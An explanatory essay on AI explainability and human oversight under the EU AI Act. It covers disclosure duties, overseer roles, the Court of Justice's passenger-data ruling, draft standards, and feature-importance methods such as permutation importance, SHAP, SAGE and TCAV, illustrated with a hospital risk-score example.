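# Explainability and control over AI system performance: testing, disclosure and human oversight

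## What are explanations of an AI system meant to control?

An explanation of an AI system is information that helps a person understand how the system works or why it produced a particular output. Some systems, such as decision trees, hardly need one because anyone can follow their if-then questions to the answer. But most of today's prominent systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights, and a person learns nothing useful from reading them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for describing such models in terms people can understand. Lawmakers have also taken an interest, particularly in the European Union, where several laws require organisations to make their algorithms understandable to the people who use them or are affected by the results.

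These laws treat explanation as a means to an end. A document or an on-screen list of reasons makes people safer only if someone acts differently because of it, for example by repairing the system before selling it or by refusing to act on a wrong output.

### Global and local explanations

A hospital might use software to score each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next day. A global explanation describes how the score behaves across all patients, including which measurements drive it, how often it is right, and for which patients it does badly. A local explanation describes why one patient scored 85 out of 100, perhaps because her breathing rate climbed overnight while her blood pressure fell. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) matches global explanations with a question a user might ask, "How does it work?", and local explanations with another, "What did it just do?"

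A global explanation can be a document or the output of a technical method, such as a ranking of the inputs by their influence on the score. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) compares a document of this kind to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists active ingredients, doses, contraindications and side effects. Winston Maxwell, a legal scholar, and Bruno Dumas, a computer scientist, wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research body whose members include regulators, companies and universities.

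Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. A nurse who knows that the score is right nine times in ten does not know whether it is wrong for the patient in bed 12. Knowing the reasons for that patient's score would not show her how well the score works for pregnant patients.

### Providers, deployers and overseers

The provider is the company that develops the risk score, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the hospital that uses the score. The overseer is the person the hospital assigns to supervise the score in use and to reject, correct or stop its outputs.

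*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares two kinds of human oversight to a gate and a switch. With a gate, usually called a human in the loop, nothing happens until a human approves it. For example, the software proposes moving a patient to intensive care, and the transfer waits for a doctor's signature. With a switch, or a human on the loop, the system runs by default while a human watches and can step in. For example, alerts go out to the wards automatically, and a clinician can override the order of priority or change the alarm thresholds.

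The two positions call for different information. According to Maxwell and Dumas, a person at a gate needs help judging one output, usually in very little time, while a person watching a running system needs only enough information, typically from a dashboard, to be satisfied that it is working properly. Maxwell and Dumas count both as overseers, but Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the person at the switch, because a doctor who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking has become a component of the process and supervises nothing. Baum and Laux accept, however, that the person at the gate is sometimes the only plausible overseer.

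### What the law wants explanations for

Maxwell and Dumas examined what explanations are for in EU data protection and platform law, two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, French administrative law and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. They identified five purposes. Three are to let people contest decisions, to give users more power and information in their dealings with platforms and other organisations, and to keep public administration transparent. The other two concern whether the system works.

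One aim of explaining an AI system is called control over system performance. Global explanations "discipline providers of AI systems to test and disclose" whatever might affect safety and quality. They also let users and overseers know the system's limits and so avoid accidents. The other aim is to evaluate individual results, and local explanations serve it by helping a person judge a single output before acting on it.

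Both purposes appear in the court's judgments on software that flags possible terrorists. As Maxwell and Dumas read them, the court required such systems to use criteria fixed in advance and shown to identify real threats, which is control over performance. It also required that the officers who review an alert be able to understand the reasons for it, since otherwise they cannot recognise a false or discriminatory alert. The court considered machine learning unable to provide such reasons and ruled it out for this use.

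The pairing of global explanations with performance and local ones with single results is not strict. In their worked example of software that detects terrorist content online, Maxwell and Dumas mark both kinds as important for controlling performance. That seems right, because a tester who reads fifty strange local explanations in a row has probably found a general fault. Maxwell and Dumas's account of the AI Act needs updating. The proposal contained no express duty to explain individual outputs, but *Article 86* in the European Commission's consolidated text gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer.

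### Three routes from explanation to control

*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises two earlier models of how explanations are meant to work. In these models, an explanation provides information that helps a person understand, and that understanding helps achieve a further goal, such as safety. The legal purposes imply three longer sequences of this kind, each of which can fail at any step.

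In the longest route from explanation to control, the provider uses a global explanation to find a fault, then tests further, fixes what it can and discloses the rest. Suppose a patient risk score depends heavily on the hour at which nurses drew the patient's blood. In the hospital that supplied the training data, nurses drew blood at three in the morning only from patients who already worried them, so the hour helped predict which patients were at risk. In a hospital that draws everyone's blood at night, the hour does not predict risk. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has no reliable link to it in use, is called a spurious cue.

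Quite a lot has to go right before an explanation leads to a repair here:

- The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that even the best methods often give erroneous, misleading or incomplete explanations.
- It must include the blood-draw hour. Any readable account of a large model leaves most of the model out.
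- Someone at the provider must see the hour as a fault. A data scientist who has never worked a night shift may take it for a clever discovery.
- The provider must be able to remove the dependence without breaking something else. Chung and colleagues point out that developers can relabel data or retrain the model, with no guarantee that its behaviour changes as they wish.
- The provider must tell deployers about whatever it could not fix, although this may cost it sales. It may also have legitimate reasons to hold back some details, such as trade secrets or the risk of helping attackers.

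A duty to disclose can also work without any technical explanation, because a provider who must state the error rate for each age group has to measure it. The weakness is that the disclosure form must include the right questions, and nobody would have thought to include one about blood-draw times.

In another route, the overseer acts on what the provider has disclosed. The provider states a limit in the instructions for use, the document in which it tells deployers the system's purpose, performance, known limits and oversight measures. The overseer then avoids the cases where the system fails, or double-checks them. Suppose the provider states that the score is unreliable for children. This has to be true of this hospital's patients as well as those in the provider's tests. The hospital has to pass the warning on to the ward, and the nurse has to remember it when it matters. She must also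 be able to tell where a patient falls relative to the error boundary, the line between the cases the system handles well and those it gets wrong. This is easy with children, but if the warning is about "atypical presentations", she may have no way to recognize one. Finally, she needs another way to assess the patient, and the time and authority to use it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators' awareness of a system's limits is not enough, and that systems also need safeguards to stop them from running outside their intended function. It cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The EDPS also observes that operators may hesitate to use their authority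 to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right.

The shortest route is to use a local explanation to spot a wrong output. For example, the screen gives a breathing rate of 60 as the main reason for the score in bed 12, but the nurse sees the patient breathing calmly and realises that a sensor has slipped. The explanation again has to be faithful, and the error has to be visible in it, which many errors are not. If the score is wrong because the record omits a drug that the patient has stopped taking, every reason on the screen may still be true and sensible. Even when the error is visible, the nurse needs enough knowledge of her own to notice it, and she has to treat the reasons as something to check and then act on her doubt.

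Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight against other evidence. It can lead to overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, though people also do this for other reasons, such as lack of time. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias. A local explanation might counteract the bias by giving the overseer something to check. It might equally strengthen the bias, since a wrong answer is more persuasive when it comes with plausible reasons. Maxwell and Dumas cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow bad advice.

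Both routes through the overseer depend on things that no explanation can supply. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not give;
- epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would reduce the risk;
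- self-control, which suffers when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk.

Explanations mainly help with epistemic access, and only with part of it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide monitoring further into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Displaying an explanation ensures, at most, that the information is available. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that research on AI-assisted decision-making has concentrated on understanding, while oversight also requires sustained motivation and engagement.

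### Understanding, accuracy and caught errors

Some experiments on explanations measure whether people understand the system better, and others measure whether they make more accurate decisions with it or catch more of its mistakes. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others. An invented example shows how much these results can differ. A doctor must decide whether each of 100 patients needs intensive care. The doctor alone decides correctly for 80 patients, and the system alone decides correctly for 90.

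| How the doctor uses the system | System's 10 errors caught | System's 90 right answers overruled | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrules selectively | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Overrules by tossing a coin | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Relies on it appropriately | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The doctor who accepts everything has improved from 80 correct decisions to 90 but has caught none of the AI's errors. This would count as a success in a study that measured only accuracy, but the doctor is useless as a safeguard. The selective doctor catches half of the errors but makes fewer correct decisions than the one who accepts everything.

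Counting caught errors is not enough either, because the coin catches as many as the selective doctor. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore draw on signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish a signal from noise. They separate sensitivity, or how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, or how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. An explanation that only makes doctors more suspicious will lead them to catch more errors but also overrule more right answers.

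Appropriate reliance, the last row, means accepting the system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Nobody achieves this perfectly, but Gaube and colleagues treat it as the condition for synergy, where human and system together do better than either alone. The selective doctor does not reach synergy, because he or she makes more correct decisions than the doctor working alone but fewer than the system.

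The table does not show whether a doctor understands the software, and a doctor in any row might. A doctor may be able to list every measurement behind the score and still accept all its outputs. A doctor may also catch the software's errors by examining the patient, without knowing anything about the software.

Among the rows before the last, the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the five patients for whom the selective doctor corrects the system would otherwise have died on an ordinary ward, and the ten for whom the doctor wrongly overrules it spend an unnecessary night in intensive care, then the selective doctor is safer despite being less accurate.

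## What must a provider test and disclose?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring people who want a loan and examining asylum claims. AI is also high-risk if an EU law listed in Annex I requires an outside check of a product before sale, and the AI either is that product or serves a safety function in it. Many medical devices need such a check, so the patient risk score would usually be high-risk.

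The provider must test the system, write up the results for the authorities, tell the deployer what it needs to know, and build the system so that a person can supervise it. The deployer must then find a suitable person to do this. These duties don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

### Testing against a target set in advance

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards where appropriate against those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers. So a provider that finds its score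 depends on the hour of the blood draw cannot just put a warning in the manual if it could have removed the hour from the model.

A provider must test its system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so it cannot look at the results first and then decide what counts as a pass. But the provider chooses the metrics itself, and that choice matters a great deal.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate within a day. A score that never raises an alarm is correct for the other 980, so it is 98% accurate but useless. A better score raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 and, wrongly, for 98 of the 980. It is correct for 898 patients, so its accuracy is only 89.8%, but it detects four in five of the patients who need help. Only 16 of its 114 alarms are real, so a nurse who answers them will find nothing wrong about six times out of seven. The provider could truthfully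 publish any of these figures, but the nurse probably most needs to know how many of the alarms are false.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors and faults, such as a slipped sensor, and cybersecurity means resilience to deliberate attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect these two legal terms to machine learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Engineers will need that connection before they can test for either property.

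Article 15 also obliges providers of systems that keep learning after launch to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In one such loop, doctors treat the patients whom the score flags, many of those patients recover, and the score may then learn from their records to rate similar patients as low-risk.

### A file for the authorities and a manual for the deployer

The provider must write two main documents. The first is technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that member states authorise to check products before they reach the market. *Article 11* requires the provider to complete this documentation before sale and keep it up to date, and *Annex IV* lists its contents. The second is the instructions for use, which *Article 13* requires for deployers.

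| Subject | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Expected accuracy, test methods, signed test reports, and why the metrics suit the system | Expected accuracy, the metrics, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it |
| Performance for particular groups | Accuracy for the people on whom deployers will use the system | The same, but only "when appropriate" |
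| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, where relevant | Relevant information, "when appropriate" |
| Design | General logic, assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | No separate entry |
| Risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, and the whole risk management system | Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may create risks |
| Human oversight | An assessment of the measures that overseers need | The measures themselves, including aids to interpreting outputs |
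| Running the system | Hardware, plus a plan for monitoring performance after launch | Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance, and how to read the logs where relevant |

The technical documentation includes a copy of the instructions, so an authority can see everything that a deployer sees, and more. For example, if the provider decided that the score's accuracy for pregnant patients was not "appropriate" for the instructions, an authority could learn the figure while the ward would not. The provider would struggle to defend that decision, though, since the instructions must also state any known circumstance that affects accuracy.

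Instructions must be both concise and complete, which is hard to achieve for a complicated system. Recital 72, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, recommends including examples of a system's limitations where appropriate (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A nurse would find the warning "Unreliable for atypical presentations" much more useful if it were followed by descriptions of three such patients.

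The duty to disclose also covers only what the provider knows or could foresee. If the provider had not noticed the blood-draw hour, an authority would have to argue that a competent tester would have noticed it, perhaps by trying the score in a second hospital. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it.

A system may also be sold before anyone outside the company has read its technical documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. The maker of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance and keeps the file in case an authority asks for it. Its incentive to comply is the prospect of a later inspection and a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps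 for smaller firms.

The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, and the amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms ("small mid-caps"). The amendment also gives more detail on what developers must provide to firms that build on their systems. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's developer must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. A developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and I suspect many developers will say so in their terms of service.

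### What reaches the overseer

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. If the system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

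*Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who needs a consultant's permission to disregard the score may well lack that authority. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, ensure the data suit the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The provider must also use what it learns from the system's operation in its risk management.

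The weakest point in disclosure is probably inside the hospital. The instructions are addressed to the hospital as deployer, and neither Article 13 nor Article 26 obliges it to show them to the nurse. It might condense sixty pages into an hour of training. The 2026 amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The amendment did not change the requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

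### Where the Act requires reasons

Despite this detail, the Act does not specify a method of explanation. The closest it comes to requiring a technical global explanation is in Annex IV, which calls for a description of the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters". It is unclear what "parameters" means here. Engineers use the word for the numerical weights in a neural network, which may number in the billions, but the drafters may have meant inputs such as breathing rate. A provider might try to comply with a ranking of the inputs, a surrogate model (a simple model trained to imitate the complex one) or a few paragraphs of prose.

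The Act is vaguer still about local explanations. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". This requirement apparently doesn't apply to a provider whose system has no such ability.

The remaining duty, in Article 14, is to enable overseers to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. On a narrow reading, a nurse interprets a score of 85 correctly if she knows that one in seven patients with that score deteriorates. The provider can print this global information in the manual. On a broader reading, she also needs to know why a particular patient scored 85.

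The wording fits both readings. The broader one suits a doctor who must approve or reject each output, because a probability alone gives the doctor little to check. But for some systems no faithful local explanation is available, so requiring one would in effect ban them from high-risk uses. Lawmakers would presumably have said so if they had meant to do that. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) identifies open questions in Articles 13 and 15 and attributes the central difficulty to the Act's breadth, since the same provisions must cover very different techniques and uses.

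Article 86 is more definite, but it protects the person affected by a decision rather than the overseer. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A bank might comply by stating that the credit score counted for half of the decision and that the applicant's income was too low, without explaining how the model works. Patients affected by the risk score would not have this right if the score is high-risk only as a medical device. They might have it if the hospital used the score for emergency triage, which Annex III lists.

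AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published a contribution arguing that Article 86 may add little in practice to the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should add most where a human makes the final decision.

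### Why the Court of Justice wanted reviewers to understand an alert

The EU's Court of Justice gave a fuller argument for local understanding in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), one of the two judgments on terrorist-flagging software that Maxwell and Dumas analysed. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold about travellers. Under the EU directive behind that law, special units compare the data with police databases and pre-determined criteria to flag travellers for closer examination. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

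The court started from the error rate: in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing proved to be false matches on individual review. (The invented patient score has a similar error rate.) With so many errors, the travellers' protection depends heavily on the officer who reviews each match. The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, and required the units to set objective criteria for the review. These must allow an officer to verify whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing is free of discrimination.

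The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Such criteria would no longer be pre-determined, and the technology could make both the individual review and the checks on lawfulness pointless. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. Travellers need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue.

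An officer can clear an innocent traveller without knowing the program's reasons by looking into the traveller's circumstances independently, just as a doctor can catch a wrong score by examining the patient. This check catches false matches reasonably well but is poor at detecting discrimination. Establishing that one man is harmless does not show whether the program flagged him because of a proxy for his ethnicity. To discover that, someone has to see the criteria or compare many cases.

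The scope of the ban is less certain. Taken literally, it covers only systems that alter their own criteria, which excludes a model that engineers train once and then freeze. But a frozen neural network can be just as opaque, so the court's concern about remedies still applies to it. The court was interpreting the passenger data directive in the light of fundamental rights, so its judgment does not govern a hospital's risk score, although a lawyer could use it to support the broader reading of "correctly interpret".

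### When the duties start

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the provider and deployer duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14, 15, 26 and 86 or of Annex IV.

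Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. This exemption gives providers an incentive to leave flaws in old products, because redesigning a model to remove a spurious cue may make it subject to all the new requirements.

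Providers of AI in regulated products may also have fewer duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act, and it can limit the overlapping requirements there. It is not yet certain, for example, that the maker of a medical risk score will face the full list.

On a plain reading, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed provisions include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no systems legally count as high-risk yet and no explanations are due. If that argument fails, deployers will have to explain decisions for more than a year before providers must give them the instructions that would help.

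### The draft transparency standard

Providers are still waiting for a standard that explains what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is a draft. Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market in any sector.

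The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is not finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it as under development in July 2026, and VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, still called it a draft on 3 November. Part 1 of the same series, on logging, went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and a draft of Part 3, on human oversight, followed. In older commentary, the number prEN 18229-2 may refer to a different document, because the project entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body, gives that number to a document on accuracy and robustness.

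To speed up publication, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, as an exceptional measure, AI standards may skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. The first edition of the transparency standard could therefore appear unchanged even if someone rightly objects that the draft is too vague about explanations.

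Portail Qualité also lists a finished international specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, on the objectives of explainability and approaches to it. Providers can use it now, but it does not give them the legal presumption.

### Other forms of disclosure

The idea of a standard document to accompany a model predates the Act. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short record of a model's intended uses, training and evaluation data, performance and ethical concerns, with performance reported separately for different groups and combinations of groups. In their example, a program that detects smiles in photographs wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. Model cards are voluntary, and developers vary widely in how much they fill in, but Annex IV now makes some of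 the same content compulsory for high-risk systems.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules in the Act, which have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice helps their developers comply. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, commit to giving the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release. The report is mainly for this regulator and describes the model and its expected behaviour, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The 2026 amendment kept the code. According to its preamble, following a code brings no presumption of conformity, but developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

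In American law, by contrast, an explanation can exempt clinical software from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device and needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the statute sets the test.

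The EU requires testing and documentation whether or not a doctor can follow the system's reasons. The American exemption drops the regulator's review because the doctor can follow them, which makes the doctor the main safeguard. But a product qualifies based on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so it can be exempt even if busy doctors never look at the reasons.

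## How can the behaviour of a whole model be explained?

The AI Act leaves the method of explanation to the provider, and two sound methods can give different answers about the same model. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 inputs and ranked the inputs in two ways. Temperature, season and humidity were in the top six both times, but in a different order. Both rankings were correct. One measured how much worse the model predicted after the researchers shuffled an input's values, and the other measured how much worse a new model predicted when trained without that input. An authority therefore learns very little from a provider's list of "most important inputs" if the provider doesn't name the method.

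Most of the methods below treat the model as a black box. A tester changes the inputs and observes how the outputs change, without examining the model's weights.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one input. A tester first measures the risk score's average error on past patients with recorded outcomes. The tester then shuffles one column of the data, such as breathing rate, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures the error again.

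importance of an input = average error after shuffling it − average error before

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the model's error after an input is shuffled by its original error, instead of subtracting one from the other. A result of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error, and a result of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on that input. The method takes little computation because it does not require training a new model. Shuffling each of 50 inputs ten times takes 500 runs through the test data.

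Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with the weight of an adult. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its outputs for them may be nonsense. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the scores can then mislead. In an extreme example from Ewald and colleagues, a model takes an input and subtracts an exact copy of it, so the two always cancel out. When the tester shuffles one of them, they stop cancelling and the average squared error rises from 1 to 3. The input looks important, although it has no relation to the outcome and never affected a real prediction.

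The tester could shuffle weights only among patients of similar age. This avoids creating newborns with adult weights, but the score now measures only what weight adds once the patient's age is known. Two inputs that carry the same information can then both score near zero, even if the model would be useless without the pair. For this reason, Molnar and colleagues suggest shuffling related inputs as a group.

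Spurious cues cause a different problem. On data from the hospital where the model was trained, the hour of the blood draw has a high importance, just as a legitimate input would. In a hospital that draws everyone's blood at three in the morning, shuffling the hours changes nothing because they are all the same, so the hour's importance is exactly zero even though it inflates every patient's score.

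An importance score also describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues study the whole set of models that predict about equally well, which they call a Rashomon set, and show that an input may be vital to one and irrelevant to another. They therefore report the highest and lowest importance that an input has within the set. This range let them study COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in its scores. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) likewise computes importance across all the good models, because results from a single one are unstable. A provider that retrains its risk score should therefore recompute its list of important inputs, which may change even if accuracy stays the same.

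### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows whether a faster breathing rate raises or lowers the risk score, which an importance score does not. The tester sets every patient's breathing rate to 10, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. The tester then repeats this for 12, 14 and so on, and plots the average output against breathing rate.

partial dependence at value v = average output over all patients, with the input set to v for everyone

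With 20 values and 10,000 patients, one graph takes 200,000 predictions, which a computer can make easily. The tester does not need to know any outcomes. A graph for the hour of the blood draw would show a peak at three in the morning, which a nurse should find odd. This method also has the problem of impossible patients, but its worst weakness is that it averages the predictions.

Suppose a transplant program flags a case (output 1) exactly when donor and recipient differ in sex. Half the donors and half the recipients are women, and the donor's sex is independent of the recipient's. To draw the graph for the donor's sex, the tester first sets every donor's sex to female. The program then flags the half of cases in which the recipient is a man, so the average output is 0.5. When the tester sets every donor's sex to male, the program flags the other half, and the average is again 0.5. The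 graph is therefore flat, as is the graph for the recipient's sex, so both inputs look irrelevant even though together they fully determine the output.

Permutation importance does not have this limitation. The program's predictions match its own rule perfectly, but after the tester shuffles the donors' sex, the predictions are wrong half the time.

The tester can repair the graph by drawing one line for each case instead of the average. Half the lines would then go up and half would go down. Molnar and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data in which an input raises the outcome in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. A graph of both inputs at once would also show the transplant rule, but the tester must choose which pair to plot. With 50 inputs there are 1,225 pairs, and some rules involve three or more inputs.

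### Shapley values: SHAP and SAGE

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a model, the tester treats its inputs as the members. The tester adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the model's output, and averages each input's credit over all possible orders.

SHAP applies this to one output, so each credit is a change in one patient's score. To rank features for the whole model, testers often average the absolute values of these credits over all patients. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which directly divides the model's accuracy among the features.

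value of a set of inputs = error with no inputs − error with only that set

credit of an input = average, over all orders, of the value it adds when it joins

In the transplant example, the best guess without any inputs is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25. Knowing only the donor's sex does not help, so the error remains 0.25. Once both inputs are known, the error drops to zero. The input added last gets the full 0.25, and each input is added last in half of the orders, so each gets 0.125. SAGE correctly gives both inputs credit. But two inputs that each contributed 0.125 on their own would get the same scores, so a reader can tell from the scores that both inputs matter, but not that they matter only in combination.

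The two methods also measure different things. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 inputs of pure noise, none of which could predict the outcome, and the model learned accidental patterns. Permutation importance on fresh data was about zero for every input, since none improved the predictions, while average SHAP values showed which inputs the model was using. A provider looking for spurious cues needs to know which inputs the model uses, whether or not they improve its predictions.

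Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because even 20 inputs form over a million possible sets, so in practice testers sample some of the orders in which inputs can be added. Covert and colleagues found that computing SAGE values by averaging individual SHAP explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their direct method.

The tester must also decide how to run a model with inputs missing. Filling the gaps with values from random patients creates unrealistic cases, such as newborns of adult size. Filling them with values that fit the known inputs avoids this, but can assign importance to inputs that the model ignores. If two inputs always move together, SAGE with gaps filled this way gives them equal importance even when the model uses only one. An authority that asks whether a credit-scoring model uses ethnicity could therefore get different answers depending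 on how the provider filled the gaps.

A ranking of inputs also doesn't show which ones the provider can safely delete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley scores are a poor guide to choosing inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a more worrying result by Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how a neural network behaves.

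### Concept-based tests

Shuffling a column makes sense in a table, where the column means the same thing for every patient, but the top left pixel of an X-ray has no fixed meaning. When Covert and colleagues removed single pixels from images of handwritten digits and retrained the model each time, the scores were meaningless because losing one pixel made almost no difference.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces pixels with concepts that people can name. Suppose that a system detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, and a tester worries that it is really detecting the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment. The test has four steps:

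1. The tester collects X-rays that show a drain and random X-rays for comparison.
2. The tester runs both sets through the neural network and records the numbers inside one of its layers. A simple classifier then finds the direction, in those numbers, that separates drains from the rest.
3. For each X-ray of a collapsed lung, the tester calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "collapsed lung".
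4. The TCAV score is the share of these X-rays for which it would.

If the score rises for 170 of 200 X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.85. The tester checks that this result is not due to chance by repeating the procedure with other random images, and also with random images in place of the images of drains.

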